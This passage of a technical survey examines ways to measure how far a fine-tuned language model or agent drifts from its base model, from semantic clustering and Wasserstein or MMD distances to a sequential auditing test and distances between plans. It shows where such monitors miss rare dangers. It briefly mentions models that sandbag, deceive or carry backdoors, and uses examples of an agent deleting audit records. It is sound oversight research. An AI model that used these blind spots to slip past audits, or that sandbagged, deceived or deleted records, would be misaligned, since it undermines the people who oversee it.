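| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 66% | 76% |

Even the best methods get more than one pair in ten wrong. Some of these errors may come from the human labels, since people also disagree about groupings. For *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which clusters factual claims from many models' texts, two people rated the quality of 100 clusters from 1 to 5, and their ratings correlated at only 0.44. But they agreed 87% of the time on the simpler question of whether a missing claim belonged in a cluster.

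Even with perfect sorting, a small sample does not contain every meaning. McCabe and colleagues calculate that if meanings are distributed like word frequencies, with a few common and the rest increasingly rare, ten samples will probably miss at least one when there are more than four meanings. Semantic entropy estimated from ten samples is therefore usually too low.

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught, and the researchers used their solution. A sample with many one-off observations has probably missed a lot. If ten answers fall into five groups and three of the groups contain one answer each, the sample covers an estimated 1 − 3/10, or 70%, of the distribution. The estimated number of meanings is then 5/0.7, or about seven. A refined version of this correction reduced the average squared error of the entropy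 estimates for every model and dataset they tested, and by more than half on biomedical questions. They measured the error against an estimate from 100 samples.

The correction adds probability for unseen meanings but can't identify them, so it has limited use for comparing two models. If two models each put 30% of their probability on unseen meanings, those could be the same meanings or entirely different ones.

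Hoche and colleagues argue that all these methods are weakest in how they compare answers, and that the comparison should test factual equivalence, meaning whether two answers give the same fact in reply to the question. They sampled many answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B and had another model mark them as right or wrong. Then they trained an encoder, a network that produces embeddings, to place two right answers close together and a wrong one further away. Replacing the original similarities with the encoder's improved 120 of 126 results in detecting wrong answers. The encoder also took about a thirtieth as long as an entailment classifier, because it reads each answer once instead of reading every pair.

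These tests show that better grouping helps catch mistakes, which is weaker evidence that it helps compare a model with its base. Hoche and colleagues report that the encoder groups identical wrong answers correctly, but it was never trained to separate two different wrong answers. A safety comparison has to distinguish a mildly wrong answer from a lethal one. Raveendran and colleagues used the same kind of test to show that embeddings could replace entailment with little loss, and they tuned their thresholds for each model and dataset to maximize error detection. That tuning requires answers labeled right or wrong, and no one has those labels for every prompt that a deployed model receives.

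### When sameness does not carry over

Greedy sorting compares a new answer with only one member of each group. That works if equivalence is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Real judges' matches aren't always transitive. For example, if three answers about how long to wait between doses are "about four hours", "four to six hours" and "about six hours", a judge may match the second with both the first and the third, but not the first with the third.

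The result then depends on which answer comes first. Suppose half of the base model's 20 answers are "about four hours" and half are "four to six hours", while half of the changed model's answers are "four to six hours" and half are "about six hours". If the first answer drawn from the pool is "four to six hours", all the answers join its group and the total variation distance is zero. If it is "about four hours", the "about six hours" answers form their own group, the distance is 0.5, and the estimated KL(changed || base) is infinite. If it is "about six hours", the distance is again 0.5, but the KL is 0.69.

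Repeating the sorting on several shuffles of the pool reveals this instability but doesn't remove it. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) avoids it by merging all steps connected by a chain of matches. The order then no longer matters, but a long chain can join answers that have little in common. *What and Whose Knowledge?* breaks up oversized groups in a second pass with DBSCAN. One could also require a new answer to match every member of a group, which prevents chains but creates more groups and makes the result partly depend on order again.

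Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, assumes that the judge makes random errors. The judge compares every pair of answers, and each "same" verdict becomes a link in a network. The judge links two answers with one probability if they have the same meaning and a lower one if they don't. Spectral clustering then looks for densely linked blocks, so a few wrong verdicts don't change the groups. Liu proves that the estimated entropy converges to the true value as the number of answers grows.

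The proof requires that the answers fall into separate groups and that errors are independent of one another. It would not help with the waiting times, where the middle answer belongs equally to both groups, or with a judge who overlooks every hedge. The method also needs a separate estimate of the number of groups.

Results also depend on an arbitrary choice of threshold. In McCabe and colleagues' test, widening DBSCAN's radius from 0.05 to 0.15 cut agreement with the person from 82% to 66% on questions with several meanings. Reporting the divergence at several thresholds is safer than reporting it at one, because readers can then see whether a conclusion depends on the threshold.

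### Long texts

Two one-sentence answers usually agree or disagree, but two biographies may agree on nine facts and differ on the tenth. Two-way entailment puts two texts in the same group only if each entails the other, so nearly every long text would be in its own group. The estimated divergence between any two models, or between a model and itself, would then be close to its maximum.

To measure semantic entropy in long texts, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims from them. Asking the model to rewrite a sentence did not work, because one version might describe the person's family and the next the person's job. So for each claim, they had a language model write questions that the claim would answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and computed the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim.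 Researchers could ask a changed model and its base the same questions, replacing one comparison of long texts with many comparisons of short ones.

Comparing claims one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose the base model recommends only drug A in half of its answers and only drug B in the other half. The changed model recommends both drugs in half of its answers and neither in the rest. Each drug appears in half of each model's answers, so the divergence for each claim is zero, even though the two models never give the same advice. Grouping answers by their full set of claims would reveal the difference, but ten claims can form 1,024 sets, far too many to estimate their frequencies from 20 samples.

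### Small differences that decide the matter

In a safety comparison, the most dangerous grouping error is to merge two answers that differ in one crucial word, such as "can" and "can't", because this would hide the whole difference between the 18/2 and 14/6 samples.

Embeddings are prone to this error. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers and changed only the key fact in each, creating pairs that contradict each other. A general-purpose encoder gave these pairs an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. Grewal and colleagues recommend cosine similarity because it is more forgiving than entailment. In one of their examples, two answers that both say heated ice melts and then boils scored 0.893. The figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that a threshold loose enough to accept a harmless paraphrase could also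 accept a contradiction.

The encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained addresses this directly, because a wrong answer to the same question usually shares most of its words with the right one. Including the question also raised the chance of ranking a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one, from 74.2% to 75.9%.

Splitting answers too finely can also overstate a model's uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television service launched. Some answers gave the full date and others only the year, so their method put these in separate groups and flagged the model as unsure. How finely to split depends on the use, since the exact date is irrelevant in a quiz but could decide a court case about a deadline.

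*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* offers a simple check for merging errors, which counts how often one group contains both an answer that matches the reference and one that does not. A safety team could do the same with its own pairs of safe and unsafe answers that differ only in a dose or a negation. If the grouping merged the two answers in a pair, the team would know that it could not treat a low divergence as evidence that the danger was absent.

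Software can also check critical details separately, for example by extracting each dose as a number and each recommendation as a yes or no. Two answers then share a group only if these details and their general meaning both match. This creates more groups, so it requires more samples, and it catches differences only in the details that someone thought to list.

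## Measures that count how different two meanings are

When answers are sorted into groups, any two count as either the same or completely different. Suppose the base model tells patients to wait four hours between doses 98% of the time, to wait five hours 1% of the time, and that they needn't wait at all 1% of the time. One changed model moves 20 percentage points from "four hours" to "five hours", and another moves them to "no need to wait" instead. If each answer has its own group, both models are 0.46 nats from the base, although only the second gives much more dangerous advice. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of semantic entropy in *Kernel Language Entropy*, because it separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as from "house".

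Graded measures replace the yes-or-no verdict with a number for how much two outputs differ. Everything then depends on where that number comes from.

### Moving probability at the lowest cost

The Wasserstein distance treats a distribution as a pile of sand spread over the possible outcomes, and asks how much work it takes to reshape the base model's pile into the changed model's. Someone first sets a cost c(x, y) for moving one unit of probability from outcome x to outcome y. A transport plan P lists how much probability goes from each x to each y. It must use up exactly the base model's probabilities and produce exactly the changed model's. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

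W = min Σ P(x, y) · c(x, y), taken over all such plans P.

If the distance from "four hours" to "five hours" is 0.1 and the distance from "four hours" to "no need to wait" is 1, then the first changed model is 0.02 from the base model and the second is 0.2.

*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model naming what it sees in a picture of a small cat. In a simplified version, the base model always says "cat", one changed model always says "kitten" and another always says "table". The KL divergence from the base is infinite for both changed models, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is ln 2 for both. If the cost is 0.2 from "cat" to "kitten" and 1 from "cat" to "table", the Wasserstein distance is 0.2 for the "kitten" model and 1 for the "table" model.

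The choice of plan matters when the distributions overlap. Suppose the base model outputs "cat" 80% of the time and "dog" 20%, while the changed model outputs "kitten" 80% and "dog" 20%. The best plan, which minimizes probability moved times distance, leaves "dog" alone and moves 0.8 from "cat" to "kitten" over a distance of 0.2, for a total of 0.16. Moving the 0.2 on "dog" to "kitten" and replacing it with 0.2 from "cat" would produce the same distribution with a larger total.

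In the special case of hard groups, where the distance between two outputs is 0 within a group and 1 across groups, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance over the groups.

### A training penalty built on transport

Wasserstein policy regularization, a method from Na and colleagues, replaces the KL penalty in RLHF with a Wasserstein distance. At every position of an answer, it compares the next-token distributions of the trained model and the reference model. It defines the distance between two tokens as the Euclidean distance between their embeddings in the reference model, which stay fixed during training.

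Finding the exact lowest-cost plan over a whole vocabulary at every position would take far too long, so Na and colleagues use the Sinkhorn distance, which favors plans that spread probability over many routes and can be computed quickly. The algorithm starts with a table that has a row and a column for every token, and fills each cell with exp(−λ · cost), so low-cost moves get large entries. It multiplies each row by a factor that makes the row sum to the changed model's probability for that token, then scales the columns the same way to match the base model's probabilities. Scaling the columns changes the row sums, so the algorithm repeats both steps until the factors settle. A larger λ brings the result closer to the true Wasserstein distance. Na and colleagues set λ to 100 and ran 10 rounds for one task and up to 50 for the other.

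The row factors also give, for each token, the rate at which the distance would grow if the changed model gave that token slightly more probability. Training subtracts β times each sampled token's rate from the reward, just as the usual method subtracts β times the log ratio.

Two shortcuts keep the computation manageable. The method stores distances only between each token and its 512 nearest neighbours, and treats every other token as infinitely far away. It also keeps only the 128 likeliest tokens from each model, along with the sampled one, and groups the rest together. With these shortcuts, the method increased the time for 1,000 training steps from 4.48 to 4.59 hours (2.5%) and peak memory use from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

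The researchers trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, to summarize Reddit posts and to hold conversations. They tuned β separately for each kind of penalty, and GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs. The Wasserstein version had a win rate of 0.608 against the KL version on summaries and 0.616 on conversations. With the larger Gemma-7B, the win rate on summaries was only 0.532.

These results are not evidence about safety, because the judge was told to assess summaries on relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency, and conversations only on which reply was more helpful. The Wasserstein and KL penalties were also closely correlated in training (0.917). On a common scale, the Wasserstein penalty rose only 0.579 times as fast as the KL penalty, so it penalized the same changes less.

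Na and colleagues also tested whether the penalty reflects differences in meaning, using BERTScore, which rates the similarity of two texts from their embeddings. Lower penalties went with more similar answers, but the correlation was weak, at 0.22 on summaries and 0.17 on conversations. The correlations for the KL penalty were 0.17 on summaries and 0.02 on conversations.

We would expect a weak correlation from a method that compares single tokens position by position. "I'll delete the old logs" and "The old logs can go" mean the same thing, but if a model switches from one to the other, the method still counts the change from "I'll" to "The" at the first position. Token-level Wasserstein distances also do not in general add up to the distance between two distributions over whole answers, because they have no equivalent of the chain rule that makes token-level KLs add up to the string KL.

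### Whether opposites are far apart

An embedding-based measure of semantic difference is only useful for safety if it puts "safe" far from "dangerous". Embeddings tend to put opposites close together because they appear in the same contexts. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", which differ only in the last word.

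Korun (2026), in *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, examined 231 pairs of opposites in the token embeddings of 11 older models, including BERT and GPT-2. The embeddings were grouped into 40 clusters. Opposites in the same cluster had a cosine similarity between 0.65 and 0.75, while those in different clusters had a similarity between 0.40 and 0.50. The average pair of tokens had a similarity of about 0.42 in BERT and 0.27 in GPT-2.

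This affects a measure whose transport cost is one minus the cosine similarity. Moving 20% of the probability from a word to its opposite, at a similarity of 0.7, gives a total of 0.06. Moving it to a random word, at BERT's average similarity of 0.42, gives about 0.12. The measure would therefore penalize reversing the advice about half as much as talking nonsense. Korun's models are old, so the figures may not carry over to Gemma, but a developer could run the same check on the word pairs that matter before relying on such a measure.

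Larger units of text have the same problem. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports that opposites also look alike in contextual embeddings, which take the surrounding words into account. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) replaced words in sentences with their opposites or negated them, but the expected large change in the embeddings did not clearly appear in any of the models tested. Hoche and colleagues found that contradictory answers such as "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital" had an average similarity of 0.87 when measured with a language model's internal states, and 0.91 with a separate sentence encoder.

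Safety tools that already use embeddings can give contradictory answers a low drift score. *SAHOO* (2026), a set of safeguards for AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, scores semantic drift as (1 − cosine similarity)/2 between a baseline answer and the current one. If the two answers contradict each other but have a similarity of 0.91, the drift score would be 0.045, compared with 0.5 for unrelated answers.

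Counter-fitting, one remedy, adjusts finished embeddings by pushing known opposites apart and pulling synonyms together, but it needs a list of the pairs. A developer can also set the important distances by hand.

### Kernels on whole answers

Comparing whole answers avoids the problem with comparing single tokens. The simplest method is to sample answers from both models and average the similarity over all cross-model pairs. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) samples ten answers per prompt from each model and defines the semantic distance between the models as one minus the average cosine similarity over the 100 pairs.

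The average distance between two models' answers isn't zero when the models are identical, because it includes the variation in each model's own answers. Suppose a model says yes half the time and no half the time, and the two answers have a similarity of 0.2. Two random answers from it then have an average similarity of 0.6, so its average distance from itself is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) removes that part. It uses a kernel, a similarity function that meets a mathematical condition ensuring that the result can't be negative:

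Squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is the average similarity between two answers from the changed model, plus the average similarity between two answers from the base model, minus twice the average similarity between one answer from each.

If the base model answers no 90% of the time and the changed model 70%, and the kernel is 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise, MMD² is 0.08. This all-or-nothing kernel sorts answers into hard groups. *AgentProv* (2026) uses one to check whether a provider is serving the AI agent it advertises, by comparing how often the agent picks each tool in a set of test situations. With a graded kernel that gives yes and no a similarity of s, MMD² becomes 0.08 × (1 − s). At a similarity of 0.91, it falls to 0.007, about an eleventh as large. A graded kernel that rates opposites as similar is therefore worse than hard groups.

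Some kernels ignore meaning. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) checks which model a commercial service is running by comparing its whole answers with those of a reference copy. The test needs only samples, not the models' probabilities (*DiFR*, 2025). Its kernel counts the positions at which two texts have the same character or token, so adding a word at the start of an answer can destroy the match. This suits a test for any difference, but it also detects harmless rewording.

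The MMD can also reflect unintended differences. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the MMD between two instances of the same model can be quite large, even when a reputable provider runs one of them, because the software used to run models varies. As with grouped answers, an auditor needs a baseline from an unchanged model.

Two measures can agree with each other and still miss the differences a safety team cares about. In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) gave 10,000 prompts to 32 models and embedded every answer. They ranked the 496 pairs of models by the average distance between answers to the same prompt, and again by an MMD over the embeddings of the tokens within each answer. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98, and switching to other encoders still gave 0.92 to 0.93. But the pairs ranged from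 very similar models to GPT-2 and modern systems, and most sensible measures would get that order roughly right. A safety team compares two versions of one model, which may differ in only a few answers, and the study's correlations don't show that either measure would detect such a difference.

Nikitin and colleagues' kernel language entropy applies a kernel to the answers of a single model. It builds a table of similarities between sampled answers, scales it so the diagonal sums to 1, and computes the entropy of the table's eigenvalues. For two equally likely answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If "apple" and "house" have a similarity of 0, the entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as semantic entropy. If "apple" and "granny smith" have a similarity of 0.9, the entropy is 0.20 nats.

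Hoche and colleagues compared kernel language entropy with semantic entropy on 18 combinations of model and dataset. Kernel language entropy ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one 68% of the time, against 61% for semantic entropy. When both used an encoder the researchers had trained to recognize matching facts, the figures were 76% and 73%. The better encoder improved the results more than switching from semantic entropy to kernel language entropy did.

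Like semantic entropy, this measure describes a single model, not its distance from a base model. The same is true of the kernel in *SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). During training, *SetPO* rewards a model for answers that differ from its other answers to the same prompt, so that it doesn't settle on a single solution.

### Comparing scores of a behaviour

A third approach measures one behaviour instead of comparing meanings in general. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a function that scores each answer from 0 to 1, for example for how toxic it is. The test then checks whether the two models' score distributions differ by more than a tolerance ε.

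The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the models are within the tolerance. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, both models answer and the scoring function rates the answers b (base) and b′ (changed). A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts to tell the two models' scores apart, turns each rating into a number between −½ and ½. The bettor's wealth is then multiplied by the betting score:

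(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).

When wealth reaches 20, the auditor declares that the behaviour has changed. If φ(b) exceeded φ(b′) by 0.05 on every prompt, this would take about 60 prompts with no tolerance and about 105 with a tolerance of 0.02.

Richter and colleagues define the distance between the models as the largest average gap, φ(b) − φ(b′), that any network of the permitted kind can find. If that distance is at most ε, the betting score averages at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the bettor's wealth ever reaching the threshold of 20 is then at most 5%, which is the test's false-positive limit. This limit holds however often an auditor checks, so the auditor can test after every batch and stop as soon as the evidence suffices. Ordinary tests lose their guarantee when used this way. In 24 runs per model,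 repeated Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, a standard way to compare two samples, raised false alarms 8.3% of the time for two of the three models.

To test detection, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on unsafe answers and saved ten versions of each during training. With its tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. When each original was compared with itself, the test falsely reported a difference in fewer than 5% of runs.

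Richter and colleagues based their tolerance on changes they considered acceptable. For toxicity they used 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings. With that tolerance, the test still flagged all five versions they had fine-tuned on unrelated tasks. For translation they used the distance between Llama 3 with and without worked examples in the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.17 on a standard translation measure and the multilingual Aya-23-8B scored 0.30, and the test could tell them apart in nearly every run with about 100 prompts.

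With larger models, the same method gave a tolerance of 0.0604, because worked examples improved the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 0.079 to 0.121. Aya-23-35B scored 0.123, and the test found no difference in 600 prompts. The test worked as specified, but its tolerance was large enough to include a 55% improvement.

Comparing whole distributions is better than comparing averages, because two sets of scores can have the same mean and variance but different tails. Richter and colleagues give the example of a normal and a Poisson distribution, each with a mean and variance of 1. About a sixth of the normal distribution lies below zero and none of the Poisson does, which matters if scores below zero are unsafe. But their test covers only behaviours that someone can score. They say that deception and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) may be hard to score from a prompt and an answer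 alone, and that the test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors.

### Why a small distance can hide a rare disaster

Suppose a changed model causes some disaster in one answer out of 1,000 and otherwise matches the base model. Suppose also that moving probability from an ordinary answer to the disaster counts as a distance of 1, the same as moving it from "cat" to "table". The table shows how far the changed model is from the base model, depending on how often the base model causes the disaster.

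| How often the base model causes the disaster | Wasserstein distance | KL(changed \|\| base) | Max-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0014 | 2.3 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0010 | 0.0059 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0010 | 0.0128 | 13.8 |
| Never | 0.0010 | infinite | infinite |

The Wasserstein distance depends on the difference between the two probabilities, while KL and max-divergence depend on their ratio. A Wasserstein cap of 0.01 would therefore let the disaster happen in 1% of answers even if the base model never causes it, just as a total variation cap of 0.01 would. Na and colleagues consider it an advantage that their distance stays finite when the base model gives an outcome zero probability, because this keeps training stable. KL and max-divergence become infinite in that case, which is more useful for a safety limit.

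The model that always says "kitten" is at a distance of 0.2 from its base, 200 times as far as the model that causes a disaster once in 1,000 answers. Any cap on this distance high enough to allow the first model would also allow the second.

The other two graded measures share this weakness, because all three can be written as the largest gap between the two models' averages of some test function. Changing 0.1% of answers can't move the average of a bounded function by more than 0.1% of its range. In the auditing test, the range of φ is less than 1, so a change confined to 0.38% of answers always falls within the tolerance of 0.0038, however bad those answers are.

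A Wasserstein cap limits the rate of a disaster more tightly when the disaster is assigned a larger distance from other outputs. At a distance of 1,000, a cap of 0.01 would keep the disaster's rate within one in 100,000 of the base model's rate. No embedding will supply a distance like that, so someone has to specify the disaster in advance and set its distance.

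## Comparing plans and courses of action

The text of a plan is an unreliable guide to what happens when an agent carries it out, so a difference in text is a poor measure of how far two plans diverge. Two plans can describe the same steps differently, for example if one reads "delete last year's logs" and the other lists forty file names. Two plans with no steps in common can have the same result, since an agent could free up a full disk by compressing the logs or by moving them to another server. A single changed step can also ruin a plan. If the base model's ten-step plan deletes only the old logs, the changed model's plan could match it in nine steps but delete the whole folder, including the audit records.

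Researchers in automated planning avoid the problem of wording by writing plans in a formal language. They describe the world at any moment as a set of facts, called a state. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the action is possible, and effects, the facts it adds or removes. A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if every action is possible when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. A program can then compute the state that any plan leads to.

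### Three distances between plans

Srivastava and colleagues proposed three distances between such plans in 2007. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011) uses them in a planner that offers several plans, as different from each other as possible, because the user's preferences are unknown.

The action distance between two plans is the number of actions that appear in only one of them, divided by the number that appear in either. The causal-link distance applies the same formula to causal links, which connect an action that makes a fact true to a later action that needs that fact. For example, if an agent may delete records only once a copy exists, a link runs from the copying step to the deleting step. The state distance applies the formula to the facts in the two plans' states at each step, then averages the results over the steps.

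Suppose one plan backs up the audit records and then deletes them, while another deletes them first and then runs the backup on an empty folder. The plans contain the same two actions, so their action distance is zero. After the first step, the first plan has the records and a backup, and the second has only free space, so the states are 1 apart. After the second step, the first plan has free space and a backup, and the second still has only free space, so the states are 0.5 apart. The state distance is the average of the two, 0.75.

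Nguyen and colleagues give an example with three plans in which the measures disagree. The starting state contains one fact, r1, and the goal is to make r3 and r4 true. Plan 1 uses actions a1, a2 and a3, and plan 2 uses a1, a2 and a4. They share two of the four distinct actions, so the action distance is 0.5. Each plan has five causal links, including those from the starting state and to the goal. The plans share three of the seven distinct links, so the causal-link distance is 4/7, or about 0.57. This distance is larger because a3 and a4 both supply r4, but a3 needs a fact that a2 supplies, while a4 needs one that a1 supplies.

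Plan 3 shares no actions with plan 1, so their action distance is 1, the maximum, but it passes through similar states. The state distance is 13/18, or 0.72, if each extra step in the longer plan counts as a complete difference. It falls to 0.5 if the agent with the shorter plan is assumed to stay in its final state while the other finishes.

| Distance | What it requires besides the plans | Plans 1 and 2 | Plans 1 and 3 |
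|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| Causal links | A description of what each action needs and changes | 0.57 | 1 |
| States | A simulator to find the state after each step | Not given | 0.72 or 0.5 |

Of the three, only the state distance works for plans of any form, so it can compare a written plan with the behaviour of an agent that decides as it goes. Any of the three could also be the ground distance in a Wasserstein distance between two models' sampled plans.

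Human judgments can help set the weight of each distance. In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016), Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues asked people to mark each action in a robot's plan as expected or unexpected, then fitted a formula that predicts the share of expected actions from the three distances. An unexpected action may be harmless, as in their example of a self-driving car that switches on its indicator after it has parked.

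### Swapped trucks and reordered deliveries

Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* that measures based on a plan's structure sometimes miss why two plans differ. In one example, two 15-step plans for delivering crates are identical except that one uses truck 0 and the other truck 1. Nine steps in each plan mention the truck, so the plans share only 6 of 24 distinct actions, which gives an action similarity of 0.25. Their state similarity is 0.79.

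Abdelwahed and colleagues propose a measure based on subgoals, the separate parts of the goal. A program simulates each plan and writes one character per step, an X if the step achieves no subgoal and another letter if it does. The similarity is the share of positions at which the two strings match. The truck plans get a similarity of 1. In a second pair, both plans use the same 15 actions, but one delivers the first crate at step 10 and the other delivers it last. Their action similarity is 1, but their subgoal similarity is lower.

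Their other new measure breaks each plan into blocks of dependent steps and compares the blocks. It distinguished two plans for a planetary rover that used the same actions in a different order, but it gave the truck plans a similarity of only 0.14. The researchers picked pairs of plans to show each measure's strengths and weaknesses, so we can't infer from these cases how often one measure is better than another.

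Swapping interchangeable trucks is like paraphrasing a sentence. But if truck 1 belongs to another company, a safety team would want to detect the swap, and the subgoal measure would miss it. The measure also ignores side effects not specified in the goal. If the only goal is free disk space, it does not distinguish deleting the old logs from deleting the whole folder at the same step.

### Plans written by language models

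Language models usually write plans in ordinary sentences, so comparing two plans first requires matching steps that are worded differently. *Multi-Agent Planning Using Visual Language Models* (2024) introduced PG2S, a score that uses embeddings to compare a plan with a reference plan. Half of the score compares whole sentences, and half compares the actions they describe. For one pair of plans, PG2S gives 0.83, while an older score that looks for identical elements gives 0.33.

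PG2S treats a plan as a set of steps, so, like the action distance, it doesn't measure their order. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark for Ambiguity- and Infeasibility-Aware Instruction-to-Plan Grounding* (2026) adds a term for order, based on a statistic that measures how well two rankings agree. The statistic needs at least two matched steps, and the implementation sets the order term to zero when there are fewer, so even an exactly correct one-step plan scores zero on order.

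Embeddings also tend to match the objects in a plan instead of the procedure. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) tested this on 336 records of agents doing simulated household tasks of six types, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. For each of 118 other tasks, they retrieved the record with the most similar embedding. With the best embedding model, this record had the right task type 75% of the time. When they counted only records with a different object and container as correct, the figure fell to 11%, below the 14% expected by chance. Two agents' runs on the same request will mostly mention the same objects, so their embeddings may be close even if the agents did different things.

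Language-model judges did better in that test, but they have their own problems. In *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scored each step of a robot's plan from 0 to 1 for its similarity to a reference step. Over 30 scenes, its own plans averaged 0.895, compared with 0.886 for Claude Opus 5's and 0.855 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The judge may favour its own style, and averaging over steps can hide a serious error. A ten-step plan with nine perfect steps and one ruinous step scored 0 would average 0.9, higher than the average for any of the three models.

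A reference plan can also make a valid alternative look wrong. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the trade-off: comparing the sets of tools in two plans gives reproducible scores but penalizes valid alternatives, while a language model accepts alternatives but may grade with a bias. Several remedies make the comparison less strict:

- *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) uses a conventional planner to find the five cheapest plans for each problem, and compares the model's plan with the one it most resembles.
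- *Plan-Bench* (2026) gives the judge a hint about which reorderings and equivalent sequences to accept, for 486 questions that have more than one right answer.
- *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) sets aside the tools that every successful agent used on a task, because these inflate similarity, and compares agents on the optional ones.

For coding agents, *AgentLens* (2026) treats two steps as the same action if they target the same function or if they read or edit sufficiently overlapping lines of a file. This sensibly ignores which search tool the agent used. But an edit that repairs a password check and an edit that removes it could also count as the same action.

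*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested whether agreement between an agent's repeated runs predicted success, for five models on four sets of tool-use tasks. One method had a language model read the transcripts of two runs and judge whether they reached the same outcome. Simpler measures included the overlap between the sets of action types in each run and the number of edits needed to turn one sequence of action types into the other. The language model judge and the overlap of action types usually worked best, though no method was reliable everywhere. Action types leave out what an agent acts on, so deleting one old file and deleting a whole folder would be the same type. Predicting success is also easier than finding a rare dangerous difference from a base model.

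When a task has a formal model, plans can be checked without judging their similarity. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) describes each task to the language model in plain language but keeps the exact names of actions and objects, so a program can read the plan and check it against a hidden formal model. This check determines whether the plan is valid, but it does not cover consequences that the formal model omits.

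### From small changes in action to different states

Many agents never write out a full plan. They observe the current state, choose an action, observe the result and choose again, following a rule that reinforcement learning researchers call a policy. The occupancy measure of a policy is the distribution of the states, or of the pairs of state and action, that the agent visits:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t) ].

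The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If γ is 0.99, the first 69 steps get half the total weight. Averaging the reward over the occupancy measure gives the policy's average reward, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same average reward under any reward function that depends only on states and actions.

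Small differences in action probabilities can compound into large differences in the states an agent reaches. Suppose the base agent has a 0.1% chance of making an irreversible error at each step, and the changed agent has a 1% chance. The KL divergence between their choices at each step is 0.014 nats. After 100 steps, the base agent has made the error in 9.5% of runs and the changed agent in 63%.

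This is consistent with the data-processing inequality as long as the divergence is a total. The chain rule for tokens carries over to two agents that act in the same environment from the same start. The environment responds to a given action in the same way for both agents, so its responses cancel in the log ratio and only the actions count:

The KL divergence of a changed agent from its base agent over whole runs is the expected sum, over the steps t of a run, of KL(changed agent's action distribution at step t || base agent's action distribution at step t), where the expectation is taken over the changed agent's runs.

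Any result of a run, such as the final state or whether a disaster occurred, is a function of the run, so its KL can't exceed this total. In the example, the changed agent makes an average of 63 choices before it errs or the run ends, so the total is 0.89 nats. The KL between the two error rates, 63% and 9.5%, is 0.87 nats, just under the limit. That is nearly a hundred times the per-step average of 0.0089 nats. The per-step average limits the KL of the results only when multiplied by the number of steps.

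A similar rule holds for the occupancy measure. This is the distribution of what the agent is doing at a randomly chosen moment, so its KL is at most the sum over steps of γᵗ times the expected action KL at step t. The usual penalty on actions multiplies that sum by 1 − γ to make it an average, so for γ = 0.99 the penalty is a hundred times smaller than the upper bound.

Raising the weight on the penalty can compensate for this, but the total KL also includes differences that don't affect the result. The KL over runs is the sum of the KL between results and the average KL between the routes to each result, just as the string KL is the sum of a part for meaning and a part for wording. An agent that reaches the same states as the base model through different actions therefore increases the total KL without changing the result.

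The occupancy measure removes some of these irrelevant differences, but it also averages over time. Suppose an agent deletes the audit records once in every run of 10,000 steps, and the base agent does so once in only one run in a million. If every step has equal weight, the KL between their occupancy measures over actions can be as small as 0.0013 nats. Over whole runs, it is at least 13.8 nats. An occupancy measure over states would reveal the deletion if the states include whether the audit records exist, because the records stay missing for the rest of the run.

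### Penalizing actions or occupancy

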